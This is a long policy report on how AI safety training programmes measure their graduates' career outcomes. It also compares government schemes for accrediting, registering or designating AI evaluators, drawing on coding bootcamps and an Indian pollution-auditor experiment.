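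According to an unsigned set of analyses that appears to come from MATS (2026), another alumni survey, in 2025, attracted mainly engaged and successful people. In the table for 106 of the respondents, about 95% worked at AI safety organisations, well above MATS's figure for alumni in general, as one would expect if successful people reply more often. But the accompanying text gives the share as 50% to 80% or more, so the table may use a looser definition.

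The definition of success can change a result as much as the response rate can. Braven's *2025 Jobs Report* (2025) describes graduates of an American programme that prepares students for their first jobs. Within six months of leaving college, 84% were in work or graduate school, but only 61% had what Braven counts as a quality outcome. Braven published both figures, where a less careful organisation could have published only the higher one.

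### Whether the person would have entered the field anyway

Even a complete count of graduates' jobs does not show how many of them would have entered the field without the programme. Chris Clay, who assembled more than 600 profiles of people from nine AI safety fellowships, asked others to find this out. The auditor could find nobody who had done so.

BlueDot estimated from application forms that 18 of the 342 participants in its 2022 AI alignment course were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 were doing so more or less full-time, according to BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. BlueDot searched for all the participants online as well as surveying them, so this count depends less on who replied to the survey.

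That is 36% of participants, but subtracting the 18 who were already in the field at the start leaves an increase of 105, or 31%. BlueDot then estimated that only 20 of the 105 were working on AI safety because of the course. By that estimate, the course changed the direction of about 6% of participants, one-sixth of the original 36%.

The estimate of 20 rests partly on people's answers in 2024 and partly on the career plans they wrote in 2022. The plans are useful evidence because gratitude for the course can't have influenced them. But some people who planned to work on AI safety would have given up, and others who had no such plans might have found the field another way. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course programme at BlueDot, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because the subject already interests them, so nobody can know which of their later steps it caused.

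BlueDot says it helped the other 85 find good opportunities sooner. Saving someone a year is worth something, but it has to be measured differently, by comparing how long people with and without the course took to get their first job.

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The result is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and someone who sees a one-in-five chance that the work would never have existed could reasonably answer "possibly". The most common type of publication was also a post on LessWrong, an online forum, so the figure doesn't mean that most alumni wrote a scientific paper because of the programme.

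The auditor found another survey answer more revealing. In it, 30% of alumni said they would have come to MATS without a stipend. People that determined might well have entered the field without MATS. But they may also have been willing to come unpaid because they thought the fellowship was very valuable, so the answer alone is weak evidence that they would have entered the field anyway.

The main result reported by AI Safety Camp's outside assessors was that some participants appeared to take a large step into research after the camp. The assessors cautioned that these participants may not have needed the camp, because it recruits people who are already interested. This problem is worse for highly selective programmes. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. If recent fellows do better than earlier ones, stricter selection could explain the whole improvement.

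Programmes also select people differently, so ranking them by placement rate is unfair. MATS has described its purpose as speeding up people who would otherwise take much longer to become competent researchers, whereas the camp deliberately sets a lower bar for the people who lead its projects. The camp could therefore place a smaller share of its participants than MATS and still change the careers of more people.

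### Whether the job would have gone to someone as good

Suppose Ben would never have entered AI safety without MATS, and he now works for a company that tests AI models. If the company would otherwise have hired somebody equally good, hiring Ben did not improve its work. The field gains from a placement only if the programme changed the person's path and the employer's next choice would have been worse.

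An invented programme shows how much this can matter. Of its 100 graduates, 75 work in the field after 18 months, but 55 would have been there anyway. That leaves 20 new entrants. If employers could have filled four in five of those jobs equally well, the field's gain is:

100 × (0.75 − 0.55) × (1 − 0.80) = 4 people

In practice, the runner-up usually falls somewhere between useless and as good as the graduate. If a graduate does 10% more useful work than the runner-up would have, the employer gains that 10%. The runner-up may also take another job in the field, in which case the programme has still added a person to the field.

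How much a placement helps the field depends on which workers are scarce. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviews about three years of posts and documents on hiring, finds that programmes supply plenty of young researchers but that the field lacks senior ones who could mentor them. She estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. A junior post may therefore attract several good candidates, while an organisation that loses a senior researcher may struggle to replace them, so placing one experienced research manager could help more than placing ten beginners.

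None of the 17 programmes had published evidence of what employers would have done without their graduates. The closest example the auditor found was from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements in which an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. A programme could collect similar evidence by asking each hiring manager who else reached the final round and what would have happened if its graduate hadn't applied. Managers might be too generous about the person they chose, but they know more than the graduate does about the other candidates.

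Founders differ from other alumni because they create jobs. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, said in the 2024 survey that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. He is better placed than most people to judge that. One such organisation could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, which an average would not show. But Apollo's donors might otherwise have funded another safety group, so its output can't all be counted as a net gain.

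Programmes can also help employers without changing anyone's career. If MATS screens 2,000 applicants carefully, a company can interview a few of its fellows instead of screening all 2,000 itself.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the threshold

The auditor proposed to answer the question about people's careers with a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above an admission threshold with those just below it. Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would mislead, since those admitted were stronger applicants to begin with.

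Imagine a programme that scores applicants out of 100 and admits everybody with at least 70. Eighteen months later, 75% of those admitted work in AI safety, compared with 30% of those rejected. Much of this gap exists because someone with a score of 90 was likelier to succeed than someone with 40. But applicants with 69 and 71 are nearly the same, apart from the fact that only one of them attended. The evaluator therefore fits a line to the results on each side of the threshold:

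share working in the field = a + b × (score − 70) + c × admitted + d × admitted × (score − 70)

Here "admitted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for everyone else. The terms b and d let the two lines have different slopes, and c is the jump at the threshold. If the lower line reaches 48% at a score of 70 and the upper one starts at 58%, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points, far less than the crude gap of 45.

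The method works only if nothing else changes at the admission threshold. It would fail if staff raised the scores of people they already wanted to admit. Rejected applicants may also join another fellowship, in which case the study measures how much better this programme is than the alternative. That comparison would be useful to a donor choosing between the two, but it would understate what fellowships achieve together.

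Some evidence suggests that applicants near the admission threshold are alike. When a senior researcher revisited his early ratings of 60 junior colleagues, the average had barely changed, but individual ratings had typically shifted by more than a point on a ten-point scale. He had initially rated the two who turned out strongest "somewhat above average" and "below average". MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. The study covers only people who were admitted, so it can't show how well MATS tells strong applicants from hopeless ones, but it suggests that the order of the last few names on an admission list is partly luck.

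MATS has a natural comparison group in the applicants who narrowly missed an offer. According to the unsigned analysis, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, 600 reached the final stage, 120 received offers and another 63 went on a waiting list. Mentors ranked their own applicants, so there was no single threshold, and an evaluator would have to compare the lowest-ranked person each mentor accepted with the next people on that mentor's list.

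Small numbers are a bigger obstacle. Suppose that 60% of people just above the threshold are working in the field and 45% of those just below it. With 100 people on each side, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.07

The gap of 15 points is therefore about 2.1 standard errors, just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for ruling out chance. With 15 people on each side, the same gap is only 0.8 standard errors. The last column of the next table shows how often a study would meet that threshold if the programme really raised employment from 45% to 60%.

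| People on each side | Standard error, in percentage points | A 15-point gap, in standard errors | Chance that the study detects the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.0 | 0.8 | 13% |
| 60 | 9.0 | 1.7 | 38% |
| 100 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 57% |
| 170 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 80% |

Fitting lines to the scores requires even more people. A programme the size of LASR Labs, with 12 to 16 participants, would almost certainly learn nothing on its own. If it observed a gap of 15 points with 15 people on each side, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −20 to +50 points, so a donor would be wrong to read the result as "no effect".

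The auditor therefore wants programmes to pool their data. Ten programmes, each with 17 people on either side of its threshold, would together reach the last row of the table. A score of 70 at ARENA doesn't mean the same as a 70 at MATS, so the evaluator would measure each applicant's distance from their own programme's threshold. Selectors within one programme can also disagree about what a score means, and a pooled study could check this using applications that two people had marked.

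The study would not need a new survey, because evaluators could look up each applicant's job and publications. But applicants gave their details for selection, so a programme would need their consent or another documented legal basis before studying their careers. Future application forms could include a tick box for this consent.

Researchers have used this design to evaluate similar programmes. Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) studied Dutch grants for young scientists and found that applicants just above the funding threshold won more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those just below it, partly because the unsuccessful applicants stopped applying. Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee (2018) reported that a Chilean start-up programme helped companies when it included training, but found no evidence that cash and office space alone did. AI safety programmes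 could use similar findings to decide which components to keep.

### What programmes and funders say in reply

The MATS staff member gave several reasons for not experimenting with admissions. Many in the field expect AI to match human abilities within a few years, so admitting weaker fellows now could do lasting harm. Mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing the best people, and are harder to replace than fellows. The most important results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

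These are good reasons not to admit a whole cohort at random. But they don't apply to the proposed study, which would use decisions MATS has already made and leave every fellow with the mentor who chose them. Speed arguably makes the study more urgent, because a programme has less time to find out if it is doing the wrong thing.

A limited lottery might also be fairer than it sounds. If mentors can't reliably rank the last 20 candidates for 10 places, drawing names would hardly worsen the selection and would provide better evidence than a threshold. Dutch medical schools admitted some students by lottery in the 2000s, including people their own selection process had rejected. Mentors who believe they can tell the candidates apart would still object, and MATS can't force them to take part.

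People near the threshold may also be the wrong ones to study. Someone who has rated applicants for ML4Good argued that a cohort of 15 exists mainly for its best three members, who may achieve more than the other 12 together. The proposed study would not compare those three with similar people. The auditor replied that outstanding people are the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference to people near the threshold.

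Neither side has data for this. An exceptional participant who would have entered the field anyway could still have a valuable year with a good mentor, and the study couldn't detect that. The study would help a donor decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the programme should exist.

Donors may know more than the public does. The MATS staff member said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had investigated MATS in detail several times but had not published the results. He thought that Coefficient Giving's specialists might judge the programme better than outside evaluators, because people who disagree about which research reduces the risks of AI will also disagree about which careers are worth supporting.

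Confidentiality makes it difficult to publish a grantmaker's assessments, but employers, applicants and smaller donors can't use a private assessment, and outsiders can't find its mistakes. A grantmaker can also decide which available grant looks best without measuring what any programme caused. Publishing the main assumptions, even without the confidential details, would let critics argue about them. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how grantees track their outcomes.

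### What happened when coding bootcamps agreed on a standard

In the 2010s, coding bootcamps, which teach programming in a few months and often charge thousands of dollars, faced similar doubts about their job statistics. In 2017, some of them launched the Council on Integrity in Results Reporting (CIRR) and agreed to calculate their results the same way.

Under CIRR's standard, a school reported how many students had enrolled and how many had graduated on time. It had to account for every graduate, including those still looking for work and those it couldn't reach. It reported how many were working in the field after 90 and 180 days, what kind of job they had and what they typically earned. It listed graduates it had hired itself on a separate line, so readers could see whether those hires had raised its employment figures. Schools also had to have their reports independently checked.

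Graduates who could not be reached stayed in the total and counted against the school. Under that rule, MATS's survey result would be 36%, the bottom of its range. The rule is harsh on a programme whose alumni simply don't reply, but it gives staff a reason to find them.

CIRR had no comparison group, so the state of the job market could make a school look better or worse than it was. Braven compares its graduates' 61% with 40% for their peers nationally, which allows for the state of the job market. But students who choose a career programme may be more ambitious than their peers, so rejected or waitlisted applicants would be a better comparison.

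The standard was also voluntary, so a school with poor results could stay out or leave. Schools that reported honestly then had to compete with schools whose advertisements followed no rules. Participation dwindled as some members left and others closed. Adverse selection may have contributed, but so did a difficult market for bootcamps.

BloomTech, formerly Lambda School, let students pay for their courses with a share of their later income. In April 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that BloomTech had advertised job placement rates of 71% to 86% when its internal figures were closer to 50%, and as low as 30% for some groups. Its chief executive had boasted that 100% of one cohort found jobs, but had privately acknowledged that the cohort had only one student. The bureau permanently barred BloomTech from consumer lending and fined the company and its chief executive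 about $164,000.

The bureau could act because it considered the income-share agreements to be loans. A free course or a fellowship that pays its participants makes no such loans, so it is mostly up to donors to insist on honest figures. Nothing in the audit suggests that an AI safety programme has deceived anyone as BloomTech did. The auditor found organisations whose figures differed between pages, but thought they had probably updated some pages and forgotten others.

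### What an honest outcome report contains

A useful report could fit on one page. The next table gives invented results for a programme with 40 places.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The outcome, published before the programme begins | Full-time paid work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision |
| Everyone who started | 40 people, of whom 36 finished |
| People already in such work at the start | 4 |
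| People in such work after 18 months | 22 of 40, with 2 not found, so between 55% and 60% |
| The nearest rejected applicants in such work | 16 of 40 (40%), of whom 4 were already in it at the start |
| Employers who would otherwise have hired someone as good | 9 of the 18 who hired a participant |
| Full cost, including staff, stipends and housing | $400,000 |

The person who looks up people's jobs should not know who attended the programme, because "work on AI safety" can be interpreted generously. Publishing the definition of such work beforehand stops a programme from choosing whichever measure gives the best result.

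Dividing the cost by the 22 people in work gives about $18,000 each. But the comparison group suggests that 16 of them would have been in work anyway, so the cost per additional person is about $67,000, before any allowance for what employers said. That figure is uncertain because, with 40 people in each group and the two missing participants counted as out of the field, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points, plus or minus 22. A programme that published only the $18,000 would look much better than an honest competitor, so donors would have to ask every programme for the same table.

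The hospital can't judge from a placement rate whether graduates can test diagnostic software. A graduate can get a job in AI safety without that skill, and a good tester may work somewhere the programme doesn't count. The programme could set graduates and applicants it narrowly rejected the same practical exam, have experts mark it without knowing who was who, and publish the results. If the graduates did better, the hospital would have a reason to prefer them.

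## Government schemes that recognise firms as AI evaluators

A practical exam would assess one graduate, but the hospital may prefer to buy an evaluation from a firm such as David's. A firm can be competent in ways that no single employee is, because its team can combine a statistician, a doctor and someone who knows how to attack a language model, and a colleague can check each report before it goes out. A firm can also have interests that affect its judgement, such as a consulting contract with the company it is evaluating. An assessor can examine all of this, but if the two testers who impressed the assessor resign a month later, the firm keeps its recognition and may assign beginners to the hospital's evaluation.

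In 2026, several governments began to set rules for firms that evaluate AI. Singapore created an accreditation programme for firms that test AI applications. California passed SB 813, which lets organisations be designated as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register. In Illinois, SB 315 requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The answers in the table come from AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* and from the texts of the laws, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

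| | Singapore's programme | California, SB 813 | California, AB 1405 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI Verify Foundation | The state's Government Operations Agency | The same agency, with no entry test | The developer that hires the auditor |
| Proof of staff competence | A check of the firm's testing services, but no named staff qualification | "Sufficient technical expertise", which the agency has yet to define | None at entry, though the team must have the necessary skills | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts |
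| How long recognition lasts | 12 months | No fixed term, but a report every year | No fixed term, but a fee every year | No recognition, only a new audit every year |
| Who pays for recognition | Free to the firm | No fee in the law | The auditor | Nobody |
| Who pays for the evaluation | The firm's client | The company under assessment may pay | The company under audit may pay | The developer |
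| How recognition ends | The firm fails to renew | The agency must write rules for suspension and termination | The agency can remove an auditor after a warning | No list from which to remove an auditor |

### Singapore's accreditation programme

The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. When Singapore announced the programme in May 2026, the foundation said businesses struggled to find capable testers because nobody had clearly defined what counts as a qualified AI testing firm, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

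In the technical assessment, a firm states which tests it offers, and assessors check its claims against guidelines including IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on large language models. The kit describes five main risks, the tests for each and how to interpret the results. The company assessment covers the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and whether it can do everything it advertises. These matter to clients because a firm that goes bankrupt may leave an evaluation unfinished. The firm must also commit to doing business in Singapore, but this has no bearing on its skill.

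Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers may simply run public datasets or generic prompts against a client's system. He said proper tests have to fit the application, its data and the tools it connects to. The programme will exclude careless testers only if its assessors check whether firms tailor their tests in this way. A firm that knows the starter kit might still give every client the same tests, and an assessor could find this out by reading several of its past reports.

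The programme is for firms that test generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. That would include a chatbot that summarises patients' notes, but perhaps not diagnostic software that only marks suspected tumours on scans.

Because the foundation charges no fees, small firms can afford to apply, and unlike TRUSTe, it loses no income when it rejects an applicant. But weak firms also have little to lose by applying. In the earlier course accreditation example, a fee charged to every applicant helped keep weak providers away. Without a fee, Singapore's assessors must do all the screening themselves. The foundation also wants to increase the supply of testers and offers to introduce accredited firms to customers, so it has some reason to approve many applicants.

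Accreditation lasts 12 months, half as long as IAPP's AIGP credential. To renew, a firm must show that it is still competent and meet any new criteria. AI Verify Foundation describes no procedure for withdrawing accreditation early, so a client can't assume that a firm caught doing careless work would lose its status before the 12 months are up.

The foundation also warns that accrediting a firm does not guarantee that the systems it tests are safe. A test covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time. It leaves out later updates, differences in how clients use the system and risks that arise when it connects to other companies' software. If an accredited firm tests the hospital's chatbot in March and the supplier replaces the underlying model in April, the firm is still accredited, but the hospital can't rely on the March report for the new version.

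The programme appears to have missed its planned opening in the third quarter of 2026 by two weeks. IMDA announced it on 14 October alongside a guide to testing AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* also describes it as a new initiative. Seven firms, including Ernst & Young, PwC and Vulcan, had expressed interest by May, but it is unclear whether any firm has gained accreditation yet.

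### California's designated verifiers

SB 813 became law in September 2026 and gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues instead treat 2028 as the deadline for the organisations to earn their designation.

Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they intend to use, and documents that let the agency check their claims. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, engage people with "sufficient technical expertise", manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. The scheme's rigour will depend largely on how the agency interprets the expertise requirement. It could ask applicants to find planted faults in a test system, or it could accept CVs as evidence.

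The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology well, but their employers will help write the entry rules for organisations that may later assess those companies.

An IVO could lose its designation, and the agency has to write procedures for this that take account of misleading statements in applications or reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence. Each IVO must also report annually on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence.

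No developer has to use an IVO, and the final law gives developers less reason to do so than an earlier version of the bill did. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), that version would have protected developers in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. If a designated body had certified the AI system, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

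The earlier version could have created a market for lenient certificates, because an easy assessment would have given a developer the same legal protection as a hard one. The final version makes this less likely, but it also gives developers less reason to pay for a thorough evaluation.

### A register that only lists names

From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 will forbid anyone to offer, sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering with the state. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. A firm hired only to measure how many tumours a hospital's software misses might therefore not have to register.

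To register, an auditor must submit its name and contact details, the laws under which it conducts audits, a description of its services and any certifications it holds. It must also describe its procedures, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It doesn't have to take an exam, and the law doesn't require the agency to verify any of this information before publishing it. Firms can list their staff's certificates on the government's website whether those certificates are easy or hard to earn.

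The website must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state. But registered auditors must display their registration number in every advertisement for covered audits. A hospital manager who sees an official number might reasonably think that someone has checked the firm's competence.

Registered auditors must meet standards of conduct. They may not audit systems they helped to build, they must disclose what they were unable to examine, and they must keep records for ten years. Each audit team must collectively have the knowledge and skills for the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of these requirements by following their own profession's rules.

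This register differs from accreditation because an accreditor checks an auditor's competence before granting recognition, whereas California's agency can investigate when it receives a complaint. If the auditor has broken the rules, the agency can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

Complaints are a slow way to find weak auditors, because clients often don't know what an auditor missed. Suppose an incompetent firm does four audits a year and each has a 2.5% chance of leading to a complaint. Its chance of getting through the first year without one is 0.975⁴, or about 90%. Over five years and 20 audits, the chance is still about 60%.

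A simple register still lets clients identify an auditor, read its own account of its methods and report misconduct. It also keeps entry open to newcomers while experts disagree about what an evaluator should know, because the annual fee is capped at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. California will eventually have both kinds of recognition, so buyers will need to check whether a firm is advertising its registration or its designation as an IVO.

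### How Illinois defines a qualified auditor

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires some developers of frontier models to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the state's safety rules, which include following their own published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The requirement applies to developers that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The bill defines frontier models as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

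The law requires an auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It does not define a qualified profession or set an examination or minimum length of experience, and nobody approves auditors in advance. In practice, developers judge whether an auditor is competent, although the Illinois attorney general enforces the law and could challenge their choice later.

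Read literally, the wording about experience covers a firm that has employed experts before, even if it assigns none of them to the audit. The audit report must name the people involved, so readers could look up their backgrounds. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but can redact some information, for example to protect trade secrets or security.

Perhaps few firms have the right combination of skills. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The law firm suggests that developers consider firms in related fields, such as cybersecurity auditing, and says these firms could learn about frontier models before 2028.

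Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, make a similar point and add that many specialist evaluators have research relationships with the developers they would audit. They claim the law forbids this, but its text bans an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, so an unpaid scientific collaboration might be allowed. Both help run a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit if Illinois created a new profession.

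Even a highly skilled auditor might reveal little about how dangerous a model is, because the law requires the auditor to check compliance. If a developer's plan calls for three weak tests and the developer runs all three, the auditor can truthfully report that the developer followed the plan. The auditor may see any material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read documents on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

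### Connecticut's pilot and the federal bill

Kalkar and colleagues also describe a pilot that Connecticut created in May 2026. The Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Companies that pass an assessment can use it as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them a reason to volunteer. The limit of five could let officials examine each IVO closely, but they might have to turn away a good applicant.

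The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to undergo assessment every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. Unlike Illinois, the federal government would therefore approve evaluators in advance. If the bill passes, it could also affect the Illinois audits, because SB 315 lets developers follow federal rules instead if the state designates those rules as equivalent.

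### An experiment with pollution auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that approving evaluators is not enough. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The state's pollution regulator had recognised these auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

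Their two-year experiment involved 473 plants, about half of which they assigned at random to the new arrangement. Those plants no longer chose their auditors. Instead, auditors were randomly assigned to them and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

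Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. So at least 56% of the plants that auditors reported as within the limit were over it (52 of every 93). Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they knew what result was needed.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them, so differences in skill can't explain the result. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

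The researchers introduced several changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central fund, without repeating any measurements, might get a smaller improvement.

### How far the result applies to AI

AI developers usually have at least as much control over their evaluators as Gujarat's plants had over their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations mostly happen when developers agree to or commission them. Even evaluators who take no money need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and they may face limits on what they can publish. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could see more than outsiders, but if the companies choose whom to admit, they can still exclude their harshest critics.

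SB 813 and SB 315 both forbid payments that depend on the evaluator's findings. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can hire someone else the following year. Suppose an annual audit earns a firm a profit of $200,000, and the developer is 90% likely to rehire the firm after a clean report and 40% likely after a critical one. A critical report costs the firm, on average:

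(0.90 − 0.40) × $200,000 = $100,000

Suppose also that a regulator re-examines some audits, always detects a false report, and punishes it by withdrawing recognition worth $1 million to the firm. If the regulator re-examines 5% of audits, the expected penalty is $50,000 and hiding a problem is still profitable. At 20%, it is $200,000 and the firm does better by reporting honestly. If someone other than the developer assigned the auditors, the firm would have much less reason to hide problems, because its future work wouldn't depend on pleasing the developer.

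Before the 2008 financial crisis, government approval of rating agencies did not prevent banks from shopping around in a similar way for ratings of the securities they sold. Kalkar and colleagues note that a bank that failed to get a top rating from one government-designated agency could go to another.

The prospect of a job with the audited company can also influence an evaluator. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version forbids individuals to seek or accept a job there only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor can join the company soon afterwards.

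Gujarat's reforms might work less well for AI because AI evaluators have no equivalent of a standard emissions reading, which a second technician can check by measuring the same pollutant at the same chimney. Two honest AI evaluators could choose different tests and reach different conclusions, so a regulator would find it harder to prove that an evaluator had lied. Repeat checks would better suit the parts of the Illinois audits that have definite answers, such as whether a developer published a document on time.

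Random assignment also needs a large supply of competent auditors. If only a few firms understand both auditing and frontier models, a lottery among all registered firms might assign a developer an honest firm that is unable to examine its systems. The regulator would have to draw from a short list of firms with the right expertise.

Accurate reports might also change developers' behaviour less than they changed the plants'. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that polluted too much. In Illinois, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. Any developer subject to the audit rule has revenue above $500 million, so these fines are less than 0.2% and 0.6% of its annual revenue. Bad publicity from a critical report could cost the developer more than the fines.

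Some AI developers have more reason to choose a good evaluator than the manager of a polluting plant does. The manager may already know roughly how much the plant emits, while a developer may hire evaluators to find dangers that its own staff have missed. The developer has an incentive to choose well when it will use the results privately to fix a model, but this incentive weakens when sales or legal protection depend on a favourable public report.

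The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence that recognised auditors can mislead the public when their clients choose and pay them. It can't show how often AI evaluators do so, and there appears to be no comparable experiment on them.

If the hospital hires David's firm itself, it is in a better position than a regulator, because it wants to know about faults before its doctors use the software. It should be more careful with a report the software's supplier commissioned. It could ask who selected the evaluator, whether the supplier could delay or edit the findings, and whether the supplier left any earlier evaluations unpublished.

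### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring AI companies to pay into a common fund. An administrator governed independently of both the companies and the IVOs would choose and pay an IVO for each assessment. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. This would reproduce much of the Gujarat system, though the administrator would match evaluators to jobs by expertise.

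The precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite support parts of this plan. American public companies must help fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, but the agency makes the decision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent, because it can appoint an independent expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

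A common fund would also give its administrator great power over a small market. An evaluator who offends one developer can look for work with another, but an evaluator who offends the administrator might get no work from the fund. Developers would have to show their most sensitive information to evaluators they hadn't chosen, so the administrator would need to check the evaluators' security as well as their skills.

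Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN emphasises accreditation instead. He told Fathom that people will always suspect bias when companies pay for their own assessments, and that accreditors make sure everyone follows the rules. Accreditation would be easier to introduce, because developers could keep choosing and paying their evaluators. But Gujarat's auditors already had official recognition when they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, when the true figure was 59%. Accreditors would have to repeat some evaluations themselves, as well as review firms' procedures, to catch such false reports.

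## Plans for a recognised profession of AI evaluator

None of these government schemes requires individual evaluators to hold a specific qualification. Doctors and accountants need one, and their professions also have codes of conduct and bodies that can expel people for bad work. Several groups want something similar for AI evaluators. If they succeed, the hospital could look for one well-known title instead of having to judge Anna's course, Ben's fellowship and Carla's examination. But the title would be useful only if weak evaluators couldn't get it, and the groups disagree about who should award it and what holders should have to prove.

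### Three routes in the British roadmap

The UK has the most developed plan. In its 2025 roadmap, the government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering the people who do it, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them.

Under the process route, a certification body might approve a firm's procedure for checking whether diagnostic software works equally well for men and women. Clients would know what they were buying, and firms with the same certificate should work in much the same way. BSI already uses an international standard on bias, ISO/IEC 24027, in its AI testing service. Officials thought certification against this standard could one day show that a firm's audits were consistent and repeatable.

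They also saw several problems. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has deterred many firms. Kalkar and colleagues say that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, so a company might release three to six while an evaluator waited for approval of one procedure. Evaluators combine methods to suit each client, and a certificate for one method gives little information about the combination. Officials also worried that a certificate could lead people to think experts agree on the best method when they don't.

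Accrediting assurance firms looked difficult for similar reasons. The firms offer such different services that officials doubted they could write one set of requirements for all of them, and an accreditor would have few technical standards to work from.

The government therefore gave priority to certifying people. Certification would help firms show clients that their staff are competent, and a recognised qualification would give newcomers a reason to train. A capable person can also learn a new method faster than a certification body can approve it.

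But officials' doubts about certifying processes also apply to people. If experts disagree about how to test a chatbot, examiners will struggle to decide who tests chatbots well. Officials accepted part of this objection, saying it might be too early to set up a regulated professional body. They decided to begin with a code of ethics, a competency framework and a description of the information evaluators need from clients. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with auditors, because auditing is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

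The UK Cyber Security Council is a possible model. It has one standard of competence and commitment for the whole cybersecurity profession and describes separate specialisms within it. Employers can use the standard to see what a good professional looks like, and the specialisms to find someone with the right skills for the job.

### The consortium's first year

In June 2026, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to do this preparatory work. BCS leads it for an initial year. The other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (Britain's measurement institute), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall.

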